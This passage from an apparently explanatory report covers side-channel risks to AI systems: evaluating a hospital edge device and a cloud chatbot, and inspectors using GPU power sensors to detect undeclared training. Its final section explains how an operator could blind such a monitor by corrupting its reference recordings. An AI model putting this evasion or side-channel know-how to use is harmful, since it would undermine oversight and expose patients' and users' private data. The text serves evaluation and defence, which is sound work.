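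The buyer can see that the evaluator didn't test electromagnetic emissions, leaks that don't show up in the average, or the secrecy of the weights. If the evaluator also tried to recover 100 images and failed every time, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same rule that applies to false alarms.

### A hospital device with a local model

Suppose a hospital uses a tablet-sized device to summarise doctors' notes at the bedside. The device runs a small open language model on its own processor and uses the network only for software updates. The hospital has fine-tuned the model on its own records with LoRA.

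The published weights are not secret, since anyone can download them. The patients' notes are the most valuable, but the device processes each one only a few times. The LoRA weights stay the same for months and may also be valuable, partly because they could reveal whose records the hospital used.

The main observers are visitors, staff, repair companies and thieves. A visitor could hide a probe near the device. A thief could measure it indefinitely but would no longer see new patients' notes. An eavesdropper on the hospital's Wi-Fi would learn almost nothing, because the notes never leave the device.

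The evaluator should buy several units, profile some, and attack a different one. The test notes should look like real ones, and the replies shouldn't repeat the secret, as they did in the experiment by Alhalawani and colleagues. The attacker gets one trace per note. The evaluator should also place the probe outside the casing, where a visitor could hide it, rather than against the circuit board.

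Suppose the attack identifies the diagnosis in 40% of 200 notes, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. An attacker who knows which ward the device is in and always guesses its most common diagnosis is right 25% of the time. The signal has then supplied

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.20$$

or a fifth of what guessing missed. A hospital might well find that unacceptable, even though the attack is wrong more often than it is right.

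The evaluator should first check whether a thief can copy the LoRA weights from storage. If so, the thief has no reason to use a probe. If the storage is encrypted, it is worth testing for leakage by varying the weights, although recovering them from emissions remains impractical at this scale. The evaluator should then run a membership test, because inferring membership requires much less information than recovering the weights.

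### A cloud chatbot

Suppose a chatbot runs on rented GPUs in a guarded data centre and serves millions of conversations a day. Its owner wants to keep the weights secret, and its users want to keep what they write and read private.

Anyone on the same Wi-Fi as a user can record that user's packets, whereas members of the public can't put a probe near these GPUs. The evaluator should therefore start by capturing real traffic outside the server, after the software has added any padding or grouping, and then try to find a rare topic among ordinary conversations. Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes millions of background conversations. Outside researchers have to pay for every one, but the system's owner can generate them on its own servers, so it is much better placed to test the claim than anyone who has published on it.

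The evaluator next tests what customers can observe, and can use two accounts to repeat the caching audit that Gu and colleagues designed. The audit is cheap enough for the owner to run after every release. ETSI recommends new security tests after major updates, but smaller changes matter too. A change in how the servers run the model, like the one that probably stopped Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5, could also create a leak.

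The evaluator should then ask whether other tenants or staff can run programs on the same machines and read the machines' power meters. If the owner rents whole servers, most co-tenant attacks no longer apply, but the evaluator still has to decide how far to trust the host.

| | Hospital device | Cloud chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed secret | Patients' notes | Topics of conversations |
| Most likely observer | Someone near the device | Someone on the network path |
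| Main signal | Electromagnetic field | Packet sizes and times |
| What the evaluator needs most | Several copies of the device | Millions of ordinary conversations |
| Measure of success | Private details recovered from one trace | Correct alarms when the topic is rare |
| When to repeat the test | When the processor, casing or model software changes | When the way the servers batch, cache or stream replies changes |

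If the evaluator swapped the tests, both products could pass, but the results would be useless. The hospital device would show no leak in a packet test because it sends no replies over the network. The chatbot might show no measurable leak outside the data centre's walls while revealing its users' topics to someone monitoring a café's Wi-Fi.

### How much priority side channels deserve

Security teams have limited budgets and good reasons to spend most of them on threats other than physical side channels. Many physical attacks need access that an attacker could use for something simpler. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. In BarraCUDA, by comparison, recovering a tiny part of one image classifier took days of recording traces. RAND also notes at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving Meta and Mistral,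 neither of which required a probe.

Architectures are easier than weights to recover from emissions, but they are also easier to steal in other ways. RAND left them out of its 2024 report partly because many employees need to know them and one engineer can memorize the details and leave with them. In its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND lists 44 ways to steal a company's methods and notes that some of those methods could be explained in a short conversation.

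The public record contains few, if any, confirmed thefts of AI models or conversations through side channels. How much this means depends on whether anyone would notice such a theft. Someone who records packets or clips a coil around a cable leaves nothing in the server's logs. Several national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and RAND concludes that counting known cases underestimates advanced attacks. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore not proof of safety, but it is also what one would expect if attackers had easier options.

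The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on how feasible ordinary hacking is, but side channels were among the attacks that divided them most. They also disagreed more about what states can do than about what less capable attackers can. The dispute over side channels in data centres therefore depends partly on secret knowledge, and more published experiments on small devices won't settle it.

The argument about access doesn't apply to edge devices or network traffic. The attacker may own the edge device. Someone who buys a camera with a commercial model inside can open it, measure it for months and destroy it without breaking into anything. For network traffic, an internet provider already has the packets, and the user can't tell whether it has analysed them.

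Side channels also matter when a defence depends on keeping information secret. Coqueret and Sentieys used a probe to recover a classifier's hidden scores, so a manufacturer who relies on hiding the scores as a defence has to test whether they stay hidden. The test is unnecessary if the classifier would be safe even with its scores published.

These arguments support different priorities for different products. Packet and caching leaks should come first, because the observers need little or no access and the defences are cheap. Devices that leave the manufacturer's control should come next if they process private data or hold valuable weights. For GPUs in a guarded data centre, better locks, staff checks and control over who can copy the weights will usually improve security more than a study of emissions, because they also stop many other attacks. A developer that expects to be a top target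 for a major state has reason to study emissions as well.

### Inspectors who read the signal

The same measurements can help someone who has a right to know what a machine is doing. Governments may one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and an inspector would then need to check that GPUs declared for inference aren't being used for training. Software on the GPUs could report their activity, but the operator controls that software and could falsify the reports. A current sensor on the power cable depends less on the operator's honesty.

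During training, a chip repeatedly processes a batch of data and then updates the model's weights. The update is especially recognisable in the electrical current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces from an Nvidia H200. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, a detector trained on the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training.

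A classifier like this needs examples of training workloads, and an operator might disguise training in a way nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the inspector first records the current drawn by the operator's declared work and then raises an alarm when the current looks like anything else. This method needs no examples of training workloads, but the operator must declare every kind of work in advance.

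#### How the check works

Kimpson clamped a coil around the auxiliary power cable of one H200 and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, done either openly or under one of five disguises, such as alternating it with inference, running both at the same time or varying the timing of the training steps.

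The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and computes 25 features of each, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current. It then fits an isolation forest to the declared work. This method repeatedly splits the windows at random values of random features. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate, so it gets a higher score $s$.

A separate recording of declared work sets the threshold $\tau$, at the score that 95% of its windows fall below:

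$$\tau = Q_{0.95}\{s(x) : x \text{ in the threshold recording}\}$$

The check flags any window that scores above $\tau$. As a continuous monitor, it moves forward one second at a time and raises an alarm once three of five consecutive windows score above $\tau$.

#### Results

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including all those in which training ran alongside inference. Kimpson had these recordings during development, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

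The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU spent only about 28 minutes generating tokens, and there was no separate recording of declared prompt reading. The monitor raised no false alarms during token generation, but with only 28 minutes of data, the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour.

Even the low alarm rate on idle chips would matter in a large data centre. At one alarm per 8.35 hours, 10,000 idle GPUs would produce about 1,200 alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to investigate individually. They would need a stricter rule, such as requiring an alarm to last several minutes or appear on many GPUs at once, and that could miss short episodes.

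An alarm also doesn't show that anyone was training a model, because the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI. As with an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, the alarm is a reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

#### Corrupting the reference

The inspection depends on the two recordings of declared work, which together form the reference. The inspector makes them on the operator's own GPUs, so the operator could interfere with them.

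| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Token generation only | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time in the threshold recording but not in the fit | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Open training added to 5% of the threshold recording | Hardest disguise missed completely | Fewer flags than before |

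The failure in the second row is obvious, because an inspector would soon notice a monitor that hardly ever stops raising alarms. The failures in the last two rows give no such sign. In the third row, the forest gives idle windows high scores because they differ from the data it was fitted to, and these scores raise the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Training workloads then score below the threshold, as does everything else.

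The result in the last row takes very little cheating. The recording used to set the threshold had 340 windows (about half an hour), and adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) was enough. Because the threshold is set at the top 5% of scores, it falls among the scores of the training windows once they make up 5% of the recording. The hardest disguise, which runs training and inference together without pausing, scores slightly lower than open training and therefore falls below the threshold.

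An inspector can test the monitor by running some known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This would reveal the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of open training, but not the one in the fourth, where it flagged more than 99% of open training and missed the disguised kind. Kimpson therefore recommends tests that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might. The inspector also has to witness the original reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In one exploratory check, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary token generation on other days.

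The evidence so far covers one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The operator in the study never adjusted the disguises to fool this check and didn't use the one that had worked best against earlier classifiers. Leading models train on thousands of GPUs, which might make training easier to spot because many chips follow the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected synchronised training hidden in declared inference in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), but they used simulated data-centre traces.

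#### The inspector as an observer

An inspector's sensor is also a new side channel, so it belongs on the operator's list of observers. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 readings a second, far too few to follow a GPU's clock as *Kraken* did. The readings could still be harmful. Fu and colleagues inferred a private fact about a conversation's author from much slower power readings, although their attacker also had other access.

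Verification can also conflict with the defences that protect weights and users. RAND's Level 4 bans devices near the hardware that holds the weights, but an inspector needs to attach one. Artificial noise that hides a user's prompt might also hide training, and an operator could defend it as a privacy measure. An agreement would have to settle what sensor the inspector may use, how fast it samples, who keeps the recordings and which countermeasures the operator may run. Before accepting the sensor, the operator could evaluate it with the same seven steps as any other observer, using the inspector's actual recordings as the traces.
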